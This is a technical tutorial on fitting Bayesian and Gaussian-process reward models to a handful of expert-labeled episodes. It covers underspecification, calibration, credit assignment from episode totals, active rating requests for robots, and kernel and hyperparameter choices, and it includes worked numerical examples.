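# Bayesian and Gaussian-process reward models trained on a few labeled episodes

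## Scoring many episodes from a few expert labels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model that uses tools, by assigning numerical rewards to its actions. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action. One complete run of the task is an episode, also called a trajectory. The rule that picks the action in each state is the policy, and training looks for a policy whose episodes collect as much reward as possible. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for how well a robot folded a shirt or a software agent investigated a bug, so an expert usually judges the episode instead.

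A reward model is a function fitted to the episodes an expert has labeled, and it predicts the reward of behaviour no expert has seen. Most reward models return a single number, but a Bayesian reward model returns a probability distribution over possible rewards, which is wider where the labels provide less information about the reward. The classic example is the Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

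In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) infer a reward function from a small amount of labeling and use it to predict a reward for every step of every recorded episode. They then train a policy by offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recordings and never tries new actions. Their agent was a simulated robot arm with about 8,000 recorded episodes per task. In one version, they had step-by-step labels for between 16 and 47 of those episodes, and the best policies still came close to policies trained on the true reward. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that giving every unlabeled step a reward of zero, with no reward model, often works well, so a reward model is worth training only where it does better than that.

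### Forty labels, twenty thousand episodes

In an example with typical proportions, an expert has labeled 40 episodes of 100 steps each, and a log holds another 20,000 unlabeled episodes of the same length (the pool). Each step has a vector of 512 numbers, called its features, which a neural network might produce from camera images or text. The pool therefore contains two million steps and about a billion feature values, and the expert has labeled one episode for every 500 in the pool.

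Expert labels take a long time to collect. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers judged 40 pairs of agent evaluations and averaged 68 minutes a case, after a two-hour training session. Each expert comparison in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), took over an hour. At 68 minutes each, 40 labels would take about 45 hours, and 20,000 would take one full-time expert eleven years. A hundred-step robot episode is much quicker to watch, but labeling 20,000 of them at a minute each would still take two months. Agents' runs are also getting longer. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examine a single run of almost 13 million tokens (fragments of words), by an agent writing a research paper. They point out that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion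 to the volume of transcripts.

So 40 it is, and 40 labels leave a great deal open. Suppose that the reward of a step is a weighted sum of its features, $r = w \cdot \phi$, and that the expert's label is the total over the episode. Then episode $i$ contributes one equation,

$$y_i = w \cdot \Phi_i, \qquad \Phi_i = \sum_{t=1}^{100} \phi_{i,t},$$

and the expert has supplied 40 equations for 512 unknown weights. There are at least 472 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the fit to any label. Move them far enough along one of those directions and the scores of the pool episodes can come out almost anywhere. A neural network has many more parameters than 512, which makes matters worse.

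This is called underspecification, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines as a training procedure's ability to return many predictors with similar error. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied it in reward models for text. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each, for 25 per task and size. On held-out labels like the ones used in training, the accuracies of the 25 varied by about one percentage point or less. But on new material, when two reward models from different pretraining runs were used to select the best of 16 candidate answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both the summarization and the dialogue task. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward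 models, similarly found that model size and the choice of starting network had the most meaningful effect on performance.

With very few labels, a flexible reward model may learn nothing about the task. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a network fits its training data perfectly by memorizing the states in a few expert episodes and assigning zero reward to all others.

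Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well, and worked out when this matters. Doubling a reward function doesn't change how it ranks episodes, so no number of rankings can distinguish the two versions, but they also have the same best policies. Ambiguity is a problem when reward functions agree on the 40 labeled episodes but favour different behaviour elsewhere.

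### What the posterior holds

A Bayesian model keeps all the candidate reward functions and weights them. The prior is the probability distribution over reward functions before anyone looks at the labels, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them: for a reward function $r$ and labels $D$,

$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r)\, p(r).$$

Suppose a robot arm tries to put a block in a box, and only two reward functions are possible. One rewards the arm when the block ends up inside the box, and the other when the gripper ends up above the box, which usually happens in the same episodes. Each has a prior probability of one half. The expert labels episodes as successes or failures, and the labels match the true reward function 90% of the time.

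The block reward and the gripper reward predict the same mark in 37 of the 40 labeled episodes, so those labels don't help distinguish them. In the other three, the expert's mark matches the block reward twice and the gripper reward once. Each match multiplies the odds in favor of the matching reward by 0.9/0.1, or 9. One match for each reward cancels out, so the net evidence from all 40 labels equals that of one label favoring the block reward. This leaves odds of 9 to 1, or a posterior probability of 0.9 for the block reward.

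In one pool episode, the gripper stops above the box with the block on the floor. The model averages over both reward functions to predict the expert's mark, as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) does for models that score the steps of a chain of reasoning. The chance of a "failure" mark is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Two things keep that figure below 1. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having few labels and leaves a 10% chance that the gripper reward is the true one. Two more labels on episodes where the rewards conflict, both fitting the block reward, would raise the odds in its favour to 729 to 1 and nearly remove this uncertainty. The prediction would then rise to 0.90 but no higher, because the expert still gives the wrong mark one time in ten. This second source is label noise, variation in an expert's judgments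 of the same behaviour, and a better model cannot remove it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents the two separately in a neural reward model. A random variable for each input represents the ambiguity of human judgments, and a distribution over the final layer's weights represents epistemic uncertainty.

An error rate of one in ten may be too low for experts. Two people who each erred that often, independently, would agree on more than 80% of marks, but Patwardhan and colleagues measured 71% agreement between professionals who compared the same pieces of work. Some of that gap will come from differences in taste, which don't arise when a reward model is fitted to a single expert.

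Most practitioners estimate uncertainty without computing a posterior. According to *RewardUQ*, the predominant approach for language models is to train an ensemble of reward models from different starting points or data samples and use their disagreement as the uncertainty. For example, five models trained on the 40 labels might score one pool episode 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and score another within 0.02 of 0.70 each time. Both episodes average 0.70, but the standard deviation is 0.23 for the first and under 0.02 for the second. However, models can also agree because they share an error. Eisenstein and colleagues found long-winded, unhelpful answers that every member of an ensemble scored highly. If the block and the gripper finished together in all 40 labeled episodes, all five models could easily learn to reward the gripper's position instead of the block's and agree perfectly.

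Uncertainty estimates from a posterior or an ensemble are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Of all the pool episodes to which the model gives an 82% chance of failure, the expert should mark about 82% as failures. A model that gives every episode the overall failure rate can be calibrated but useless, so *RewardUQ* measures accuracy and calibration separately.

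### A label for the episode, a reward for the step

An expert who marks an episode "success" provides one label for 100 steps. Offline reinforcement learning normally needs a reward for each step, as Yu and colleagues note. Some methods, such as those that tune a whole movement at once, need only one score per attempt, but most learners that could use the pool need two million step rewards.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* that in driving and robotics it is easier to call a complete run good or bad than to score each moment of it. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) suggest in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* that a person asked to score every action might even refuse.

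Getting from the episode label to the step rewards takes an assumption. Efroni and colleagues assume that the episode's score is the sum of its step rewards, as does *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021). The sum of one episode does not reveal its parts, but different episodes pass through different states, so a regression over many of them can estimate what each state and action is worth:

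$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top V,$$

where each row of $D$ counts an episode's visits to each state-action pair and $V$ holds the scores. With the 512 features in place of the counts, $D$ has 40 rows and 512 columns. The labels fix at most 40 directions, and the $\lambda$ term sets the rest to zero. A Bayesian would call that a prior, and would also report how wide it still is in those directions.

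Konyushkova and colleagues interpret a success label differently, as meaning that at least one step earned a reward, without specifying which. They found that step labels were unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful episodes, but that detailed step labels could help with 20 to 50, the range relevant to a budget of 40. Their labels came from the simulator's own reward and contained no human error, so 40 labels from a real expert would probably help less.

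An expert can also label segments of an episode, which falls between the two extremes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) analysed how this affects the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. Cutting episodes into more segments hardly reduces this loss if the expert reports a sum for each segment, but reduces it greatly if the expert gives only a thumbs up or down. They model the probability of a thumbs up as a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of the total reward. Suppose each step can earn up to 0.1, an excellent episode totals 10 and a mediocre one totals 5. Their probabilities of a thumbs up are 0.99995 and 0.993, so both almost always get one. If the episodes are cut into ten segments, they earn 1 and 0.5 per segment, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.62, a much larger difference. These results are for learners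 that keep gathering new episodes, so for a fixed set of 40 they are only a reason to be wary of a single yes or no on a long run.

### Who decides what the expert sees

In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues present a method for robots in which the policy learner runs many trials, a Gaussian process scores them, and an expert occasionally rates one. They place it between ordinary reinforcement learning, which has a known reward function and no expert, and an approach in which an optimizer picks each trial and the expert rates every one.

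Scoring 20,000 episodes from 40 labels belongs in the middle column, except that the 40 labels already exist. Their algorithm passes the Gaussian process's mean to the policy learner and uses its variance to choose which trials to show the expert. With a fixed set of labels, the variance can be used for other purposes, such as lowering the scores of doubtful episodes or dropping them from training.

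Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, is a different problem because the expert performs the task and never rates anything. Qiao and Beling (2012) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* that even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any expert behavior.

### The choices, in order

The choice of label type comes first, because relabeling episodes takes more of the expert's time. The expert can mark success or failure, compare two episodes, or give a graded score. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proposes graded scores as more expressive than a yes or no and easier for people to give than an exact reward. Daniel and colleagues argue for numerical ratings because a comparison yields a single bit, whereas people can convey roughly 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a one-dimensional stimulus.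 At those rates, 40 comparisons would yield 40 bits and 40 ratings perhaps 64 to 156, assuming that judging an episode resembles judging a simple stimulus, which it may not.

The next choice is the kernel, the function that sets how strongly the rewards of two inputs are expected to vary together. With so few labels, it determines most of what the model predicts away from them. Its input features can come from a frozen network or from one trained further on the labels, which risks memorizing them. The posterior can be computed exactly for a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise, but success marks and neural-network weights generally require an approximation, which has to run over two million steps. The last step is to check the reward model against labels held back from the 40 and the finished policy against the expert.

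## Fitting a Gaussian process to expert ratings

Numerical ratings are the easiest labels to fit with a Gaussian process, because the posterior can be computed exactly if the expert's errors are Gaussian. We first assume that a single feature $x$ summarizes each rated episode, such as the block's final distance from the box. Real episodes need a kernel that can compare 100 steps of 512 features, but the algebra is the same.

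### The prior

Let $f(x)$ be the reward the expert has in mind for an episode with feature $x$. The rating adds an error to it:

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2).$$

The noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ represents label noise. The prior on $f$ needs a mean, usually zero, and a kernel. The squared-exponential kernel is a standard choice:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

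The amplitude $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the reward before any ratings arrive. The lengthscale $\ell$ is roughly how far $x$ has to move before the reward can change much. At a lengthscale of 1, the rewards of two episodes have a correlation of 0.61 if the episodes are one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three. The amplitude, lengthscale and noise variance are called hyperparameters.

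A prior mean of zero makes sense only if the average rating is first subtracted from each rating. Otherwise, on a scale from 1 to 10, the prior mean for every unseen episode would be below the lowest possible rating.

### The posterior, worked by hand

Put the $n$ ratings in a vector $y$, the kernel values between rated episodes in a matrix $K$, and the kernel values between a new episode $x_*$ and the rated ones in a vector $k_*$. *Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), derives the posterior mean and variance:

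$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y,$$
$$v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the ratings. The first term of the variance is its prior value, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that the ratings remove. To predict the expert's next rating instead of the underlying reward, add $\sigma_n^2$ to the variance. Most of the computation is a matrix factorization of about $n^3/6$ operations, or 11,000 for 40 ratings, so refitting after every new rating takes almost no time.

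Take an amplitude of 1, a lengthscale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The expert rates an episode at $x = 0$ as $-1$ and one at $x = 2$ as $+1$. The kernel value between them is $e^{-2} = 0.135$, so

$$K + \sigma_n^2 I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.135 \\ 0.135 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y = \begin{pmatrix} -1.037 \\ 1.037 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A new episode at $x = 1$ is one unit from each rated episode, so both entries of $k_*$ are 0.607. The two ratings cancel, so the mean is 0. The variance is $1 - 0.596$, or about 0.40.

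For an episode at $x = 5$, the entries of $k_*$ are 0.000004 and 0.011, so the mean is about 0.01 and the variance about 1.00. The means at $x = 1$ and $x = 5$ are almost the same, both near zero, because the ratings on either side of 1 disagree and there are no ratings near 5.

The ratings $y$ don't appear in the variance formula. If the expert had rated both episodes $+1$, the mean at $x = 1$ would be 0.98 and the variance would still be 0.40. With fixed hyperparameters, the variance depends on how close the rated episodes are to the query point, and contradictory ratings don't increase it.

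The prediction at 5 returns to the prior because the kernel makes rewards three lengthscales apart nearly independent. As the entries of $k_*$ shrink to zero, the mean goes to zero and the variance to $\sigma_f^2$, whatever the ratings were. This is sensible for a probability model, but it can mislead a policy learner that receives only the mean. The mean is $-0.90$ at $x = 0$, where the expert gave a bad rating, so a learner that maximizes the mean would prefer the unrated behaviour at 5 to the behaviour at 0.

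### Fitting the hyperparameters

The usual way to set the hyperparameters is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability of the ratings averaged over the prior. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2} y^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y - \tfrac{1}{2} \log |K + \sigma_n^2 I| - \tfrac{n}{2} \log 2\pi.$$

The first term measures fit and is low when the ratings would be surprising under the kernel. The second is the complexity term, which doesn't depend on the ratings and penalizes kernels flexible enough to produce many different sets of them. The last is a constant. A shorter lengthscale lets the function pass almost exactly through every rating, but it also increases the complexity penalty. In the Cambridge lecture slides *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, Rasmussen (2022) concludes that this trade-off is automatic and avoids overfitting.

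It doesn't with two ratings. The table gives the two terms for the pair of ratings above and for a pair that are both $+1$, with the amplitude fixed at 1 and the noise variance at 0.1.

| Lengthscale | Complexity term | Fit, ratings −1 and +1 | Sum | Fit, ratings +1 and +1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.91 | −1.0 | −0.91 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −0.09 | −1.04 | −1.1 | −0.81 | −0.9 |
| 10 | +0.69 | −8.35 | −7.7 | −0.48 | +0.2 |

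If the ratings are opposite, the sum keeps rising as the lengthscale shrinks to zero, and if they are equal, it keeps rising as the lengthscale grows without limit. Neither extreme makes sense for the task, and a lengthscale of zero would leave every pool episode at its prior.

### A robot that requests ratings

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used this kind of model to train a robot from a handful of ratings, and Daniel and colleagues extended the method in 2015. They avoid comparing whole episodes by reducing each one to a few numerical outcome features, such as the smallest distance to a goal or the energy used. The Gaussian process maps those features to a rating. One score per episode is enough here because the policy learner tunes whole movements.

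One round goes as follows:

1. The robot runs a batch of episodes under the current policy, and the software computes their outcome features.
2. An acquisition function, which scores how useful a rating would be, picks the best candidate among the recorded outcomes, including those that already have ratings.
3. If the candidate already has a rating, the queries stop for this round. They also stop if the candidate fails a noise test.
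4. Otherwise the robot repeats the episode in front of the expert, who rates it. The Gaussian process takes in the new rating and the search returns to step 2.
5. The policy learner receives the posterior mean as its reward and updates the policy.

The candidates have to be recorded outcomes because the movement that would produce an arbitrary outcome is unknown. The learner, relative entropy policy search, limits how much the policy can change in one update, so new episodes stay near the ones the expert has rated.

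The noise test compares the predictive standard deviation $\sigma$ with the estimated standard deviation of the expert's errors:

$$\frac{\sigma(o)}{\sigma_n} > \lambda,$$

where $o$ is the candidate's outcome and $\lambda$ is a threshold the user picks. If the prediction is hardly less certain than the expert's own judgment, another rating would mostly add noise.

The two papers compute the rule's $\sigma$ differently. The 2014 formula leaves $\sigma_n^2$ out of the predictive variance, and the 2015 formula includes it. With a threshold of 1.3, the rule triggers a rating request when the variance of the reward itself exceeds 1.69 times the noise variance under the 2014 formula, or 0.69 times under the 2015 formula. Both papers report the same results for the same thresholds, so it is unclear from the text which formula produced them.

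In the two-rating example, the 2015 version of the ratio is 1.4 at the rated episode $x = 2$, 2.2 at $x = 1$ and 3.3 at $x = 5$. With a threshold of 1.5, the expert would be asked to rate $x = 1$ and $x = 5$, and with a threshold of 3, only $x = 5$. A threshold of 5 would never lead to a request, because the ratio can't exceed $\sqrt{1 + \sigma_f^2/\sigma_n^2}$, which is 3.3 here. A threshold that works well on one task can therefore be useless on another with noisier ratings.

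### Asking only what would change the policy

Standard acquisition functions come from Bayesian optimization, which searches for the maximum of an expensive function. Probability of improvement, for example, is the chance that an outcome beats the best one rated so far. Functions like this look for good outcomes without considering whether a rating would alter what the robot does next. The 2015 paper therefore introduces expected policy divergence:

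$$\mathrm{EPD}(o) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^*_{R} \,\|\, \tilde\pi\right)\right].$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the policy after an update with the current ratings, and $\pi^*_R$ is the policy after the same update with an additional, imagined rating $R$ for outcome $o$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how different two distributions are. The expectation runs over the ratings that the Gaussian process predicts, and the robot asks the expert only if the result reaches a threshold $\kappa$.

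Computing this exactly would take many policy updates for every candidate. Daniel and colleagues try only two ratings, one standard deviation above and below the predicted mean. They can skip the mean because a rating equal to the prediction wouldn't change any of the predicted means, and so wouldn't change the policy update.

### What the robots learned

The main simulated test was a flat arm with five joints reaching for a target. The policy had 100 parameters, 20 per joint. The Gaussian process received the five joint angles instead of the hand's position, so it had to learn the arm's geometry as well as the reward. A program stood in for the expert, adding noise with a standard deviation of 20 to a reward whose maximum was 1,000. Each setting was run ten times. Learning curves were similar when a human rated the same task.

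Performance remained stable at thresholds up to 1.3. Raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 cut the number of queries by about half but moderately reduced reward, and at 2 performance began to degrade. Changing the threshold by an order of magnitude made the robot fail to learn the task. Stopping as soon as the best candidate had a rating saved many queries without reducing final performance.

Daniel and colleagues also compared ratings with demonstrations, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as the rival. The movement had to pass through one or two given points, and the demonstrations were imperfect, missing a point by up to 0.1 units. The 2014 paper gives these mean scores for the best policy found:

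| Task | Expert supplies | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | Ratings | 995.2 | 999.2 | 999.2 |
| One point | Demonstrations | 983 | 977.3 | 984 |
| Two points | Ratings | 970.7 | 998 | 999.1 |
| Two points | Demonstrations | 994.1 | 996 | 996 |

Demonstrations did better than ratings only on the harder task with five interactions, where the ratings also gave their most variable result (a standard deviation of 13). With more interactions, ratings did better, but only by a few points in a thousand. The table counts demonstrations and ratings equally, although a demonstration usually takes the expert more effort.

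Direct Bayesian optimization, which uses the Gaussian process to predict the rating from the policy's parameters instead of from the outcome features, did much worse. It had not found a good solution after 50 queries, which is unsurprising because 50 ratings have to cover 100 dimensions instead of five.

On the arm, expected policy divergence earned the same reward as probability of improvement with fewer queries. It made no more queries after about 400 episodes, once the policy had settled. For swinging up a simulated pendulum, it needed less than half as many queries. A real pendulum took about eight ratings on average over three trials. The threshold $\kappa$ was 0.02, 0.001 and 0.005 on the three tasks, so it needs tuning too.

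In the grasping test, a robot with a five-fingered hand had to pick up a small cardboard box full of metal bars without seeing it. The only outcome features were the forces at the fingertips. Each of the three trials had 150 grasps, and all ended with a good grasp, after 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial needed the most because a thumb joint broke after about 80 grasps. The robot then had to find a different grip, and its forces were far from any rated ones, so the predictive variance rose and triggered new queries. With a hand-written reward based on total force, the robot also learned to lift the box in most attempts but didn't keep it in its original orientation.

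Daniel and colleagues then gave the robot a wooden pestle and reused the six ratings from the first trial, which used a box, without collecting new ones. The robot learned a policy that grasped the pestle reliably, but they ran this experiment only once.

The authors were the human experts in all of these experiments. They knew what the features measured and how the algorithm would use a rating, so an outside expert would probably need more queries. They left the question of how well non-experts could provide ratings to future work.

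Later work kept the idea of asking only about what affects the policy. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) say that the 2015 acquisition function takes a lot of computation. Their method samples reward functions from the posterior, finds a good policy for each, and selects the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then picks the query that most reduces uncertainty about that difference. In their illustration, a robot collecting food has two plausible routes that both pass the cherry and avoid the pear, so it needs ratings only for the apple and the corn. They report that in simulation the method performed as well as or better than earlier methods with significantly fewer queries.

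### Hyperparameters from ten ratings

Daniel and colleagues refit the hyperparameters in every round, starting from almost no ratings. They describe a kernel with a separate lengthscale for each feature, but their printed formula has only one. With separate lengthscales, a model of five fingertip forces would have seven hyperparameters, more than the six ratings in the first grasping trial. A model of 512 features would have 514 hyperparameters to fit to 40 labels.

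An expert who watches ten mediocre episodes in a row can easily give them all the same rating. The marginal likelihood then pushes the lengthscale to infinity, as in the table of two equal ratings. With an amplitude of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior standard deviation falls to 0.10 for every episode in the pool, including those that resemble nothing the expert saw. The 2022 paper *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* proves that the lengthscale goes to infinity when the ratings are noiseless and all differ from the prior mean by the same amount. It recommends that software check for such data and either raise an error or openly accept the degenerate result. Capping the lengthscale also works.

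When the lengthscale is too short, the opposite happens, and nearly every pool episode gets a mean of zero and the full prior variance. One check is to plot the posterior variance over the pool and look for a spike at either end. Another is to refit ten times, leaving out one rating each time. If the lengthscale varies a lot between refits, the ratings haven't determined it.

A wrong lengthscale can also make the noise estimate wrong. Rasmussen and Williams generate data with a lengthscale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fix the lengthscale at a wrong value and choose the other hyperparameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood. At a lengthscale of 0.3 the estimated noise drops to 0.00005, and at 3 it rises to 0.89. Near-zero noise would make the query rule's ratio so large that almost every new episode goes to the expert. Inflated noise would keep the ratio below the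 threshold, so the queries would stop.

A prior on the hyperparameters keeps a few ratings from pushing them to extreme values. With a prior, one can either use the most probable hyperparameters given the ratings or sample many plausible settings (Williams, *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*). Sampling is better for ten ratings, because averaging predictions over the samples accounts for uncertainty about the lengthscale in the predicted reward.

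### An expert whose standard drifts

The formulas assume that rating errors are independent, which is false if an expert grows stricter over an afternoon. If the ratings drift steadily from 0.5 too high to 0.5 too low over the 40 labels, the drift adds about 0.08 to their variance. A fit might then estimate the noise variance at 0.18 instead of 0.10, with no obvious sign of a problem.

The damage is greater if the episodes aren't in random order. If the last ten labels all come from one version of the agent, that version scores about 0.38 too low on average. Independent errors averaged over ten ratings would have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so most of the shift would appear in the fitted model as a real difference in quality. The robot loop has this risk because the expert sees the policies in the order they are produced, and might well judge a mediocre grasp more harshly after a few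 good ones.

If the episodes were labeled in random order, plotting each rating minus its predicted value against that order will reveal a drift in the expert's ratings. Otherwise, the model may have already fit the drift, and the remedy is to mix a few early episodes back in at the end and have the expert rate them again. Rasmussen and Williams note that a Gaussian process can also handle correlated noise, but estimating the correlation requires ratings too.

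### Features chosen by hand

Daniel and colleagues assume that good outcome features are already available and call finding them beyond their scope. For the pendulum, they added a second feature, the sum of kinetic and potential energy, to help distinguish episodes with a proper pre-swing from direct attempts.

When a feature is missing, episodes that differ in quality get the same input. Suppose the expert rates two episodes $+1$ and $-1$, and both have $x = 0$. With the settings of the earlier example, the posterior mean there is 0 and the standard deviation is only 0.22, so the model predicts the wrong reward for both episodes with low uncertainty. More ratings at the same point would lower the uncertainty further. The problem is visible in the ratings, which lie more than three noise standard deviations from the prediction. But if the software refits the noise variance, the noise estimate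 grows to account for this gap, and a missing feature looks the same as a careless expert. Having the expert rate the same episode twice separates the two explanations. A careful expert repeats the rating, so the remaining disagreement between episodes must come from something the features leave out.

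## Choosing a kernel and prior for whole episodes

A Gaussian process needs the covariance between the rewards of every pair of episodes. In the running example, each episode is a table of 100 steps by 512 features, and there are three main ways to compute one number from two such tables. The first is to reduce each episode to a short vector of summary features and apply an ordinary kernel to the vectors. The second is to compare every step of one episode with every step of the other and add up the results. The third is to use a kernel for ordered sequences, whose value depends on the order of the steps.

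### Summary features

Daniel and colleagues used summaries of this kind as outcome features for their robots. Antonova, Rai and Atkeson (2016), in *Sample Efficient Optimization for Learning Controllers for Bipedal Locomotion*, went further and reduced a walking controller with 16 parameters to a single number. They simulated each controller for five seconds, instead of the 100 seconds of a full trial, and scored every stride for signs of a healthy human gait, such as a bent knee in the swinging leg. The kernel compared controllers by their total scores. Controllers that fell over quickly all scored near zero, so one bad trial lowered the predictions for the whole group. The method found walking controllers in fewer than 100 trials, while an evolutionary search in earlier work had needed about 5,000.

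A summary of an episode can also mislead. In *Bayesian Optimization Using Domain Knowledge on the ATRIAS Biped*, Rai, Antonova and colleagues (2017) adapted the score to a real robot and tuned controllers with five and nine parameters in fewer than ten trials. The score adds up over strides, so a controller that "chattered", taking strides shorter than a tenth of a second, could score high before it fell. They corrected for this by multiplying the score by the fraction of the simulation that the robot stayed up.

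Another drawback of using a Gaussian process on summary vectors as a reward model is that it gives one score per episode, while most learners need a reward for each step.

### A sum over pairs of steps

Suppose instead that the reward of a single step is a function $r(\phi)$ of its features, with a Gaussian process prior that has mean $m$ and kernel $k$. The expert's rating of episode $i$ is the sum of its step rewards plus an error:

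$$y_i = R_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r(\phi_{i,t}).$$

The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of their terms, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j) = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \sum_{s=1}^{T_j} k(\phi_{i,t}, \phi_{j,s}).$$

This is the sum kernel, which adds 10,000 step covariances for two episodes of 100 steps each. The covariance between a single step and a whole episode needs only one sum, $c_j(\phi) = \sum_s k(\phi, \phi_{j,s})$.

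Sums of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian too, so the step rewards and the ratings have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the usual conditioning formula gives the posterior of every step:

$$\mu(\phi) = m(\phi) + c(\phi)^\top (K_R + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} (y - M),$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(\phi), r(\phi') \mid y\big) = k(\phi, \phi') - c(\phi)^\top (K_R + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} c(\phi').$$

Here $K_R$ is the matrix of sum-kernel values between rated episodes, and $M_i$ is the prior mean of episode $i$, the sum of $m$ over its steps. The only matrix to invert is 40 by 40, however many steps the episodes have.

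*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) derives these formulas for finitely many states and actions. Each row of a matrix $Z$ counts how often one episode visits each state-action pair, so the double sum becomes $Z K_r Z^\top$, where $K_r$ is the prior covariance of the pairs' rewards.

Two simpler models are special cases. If the kernel treats all state-action pairs as unrelated, the posterior mean is the regression estimate of Efroni and colleagues, and the model also gives a variance. If the kernel is the inner product $\phi \cdot \phi'$, the double sum reduces to $\Phi_i \cdot \Phi_j$, the inner product of the summed features, which gives the linear model with 40 equations and 512 unknown weights. A squared-exponential kernel allows rewards that aren't linear in the features.

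With a squared-exponential kernel, comparing the steps of two episodes can give a different correlation from comparing their averages. Suppose one feature records how far the gripper is to the left or right of the box. In one episode the gripper stays at 0, and in another it spends half the steps at −1 and half at +1. Both episodes average 0, so a kernel on the averages gives them a correlation of 1, while the sum kernel with a lengthscale of 0.5 gives 0.19.

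### What a total reveals about its steps

Suppose an episode has two steps whose rewards are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expert reports a total of exactly 1. The total has a prior variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with each step, so each step has a posterior mean of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.5$ and a variance of $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$. The covariance between the two steps falls from 0 to −0.5, which is a correlation of −1, because the rating fixes their sum but not how it is divided between them. If the first step is worth 1.2, the second must be worth −0.2.

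Software that stores one variance per step and adds them up leaves out the negative correlation, so it would report a variance of 1 for this episode, although its total has no uncertainty left. Computing the variance of an episode's total also requires the covariances between all its steps.

With 100 independent steps, an exact total lowers the variance of each step's reward only from 1 to 0.99. Estimating step rewards more precisely requires other episodes that share some of the same steps. Call the two steps of the first episode $a$ and $b$, and suppose a second episode consists of $a$ and a new step $c$ and has a total of exactly 0. The posterior means are then 0.33 for $a$, 0.67 for $b$ and −0.33 for $c$, each with a variance of 0.33. The second rating raised the estimate for $b$ even though the second episode doesn't contain that step.

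The kernel can also make the model more certain about how to divide the credit. If the two steps have a prior correlation $\rho$, each has a posterior variance of $(1-\rho)/2$, or 0.05 when $\rho$ is 0.9. The model then splits the credit almost evenly and is nearly certain of the split, purely because it assumes that similar steps earn similar rewards. Consecutive video frames usually look alike, so if the expert gave a low rating because the gripper let go of the block in one frame, the even split will be wrong and the model's uncertainty far too small.

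### Credit assignment in small worlds

Novoseller and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known true reward, so they could check the result against it. Their agent runs two episodes, a user picks the better one, and the agent updates its posterior over the rewards of state-action pairs. It then draws two pairs from the posterior, each with a reward function and a model of the environment, computes the best policy for each pair, and runs these policies to produce the next two episodes. A more uncertain posterior gives more varied draws and therefore more exploration.

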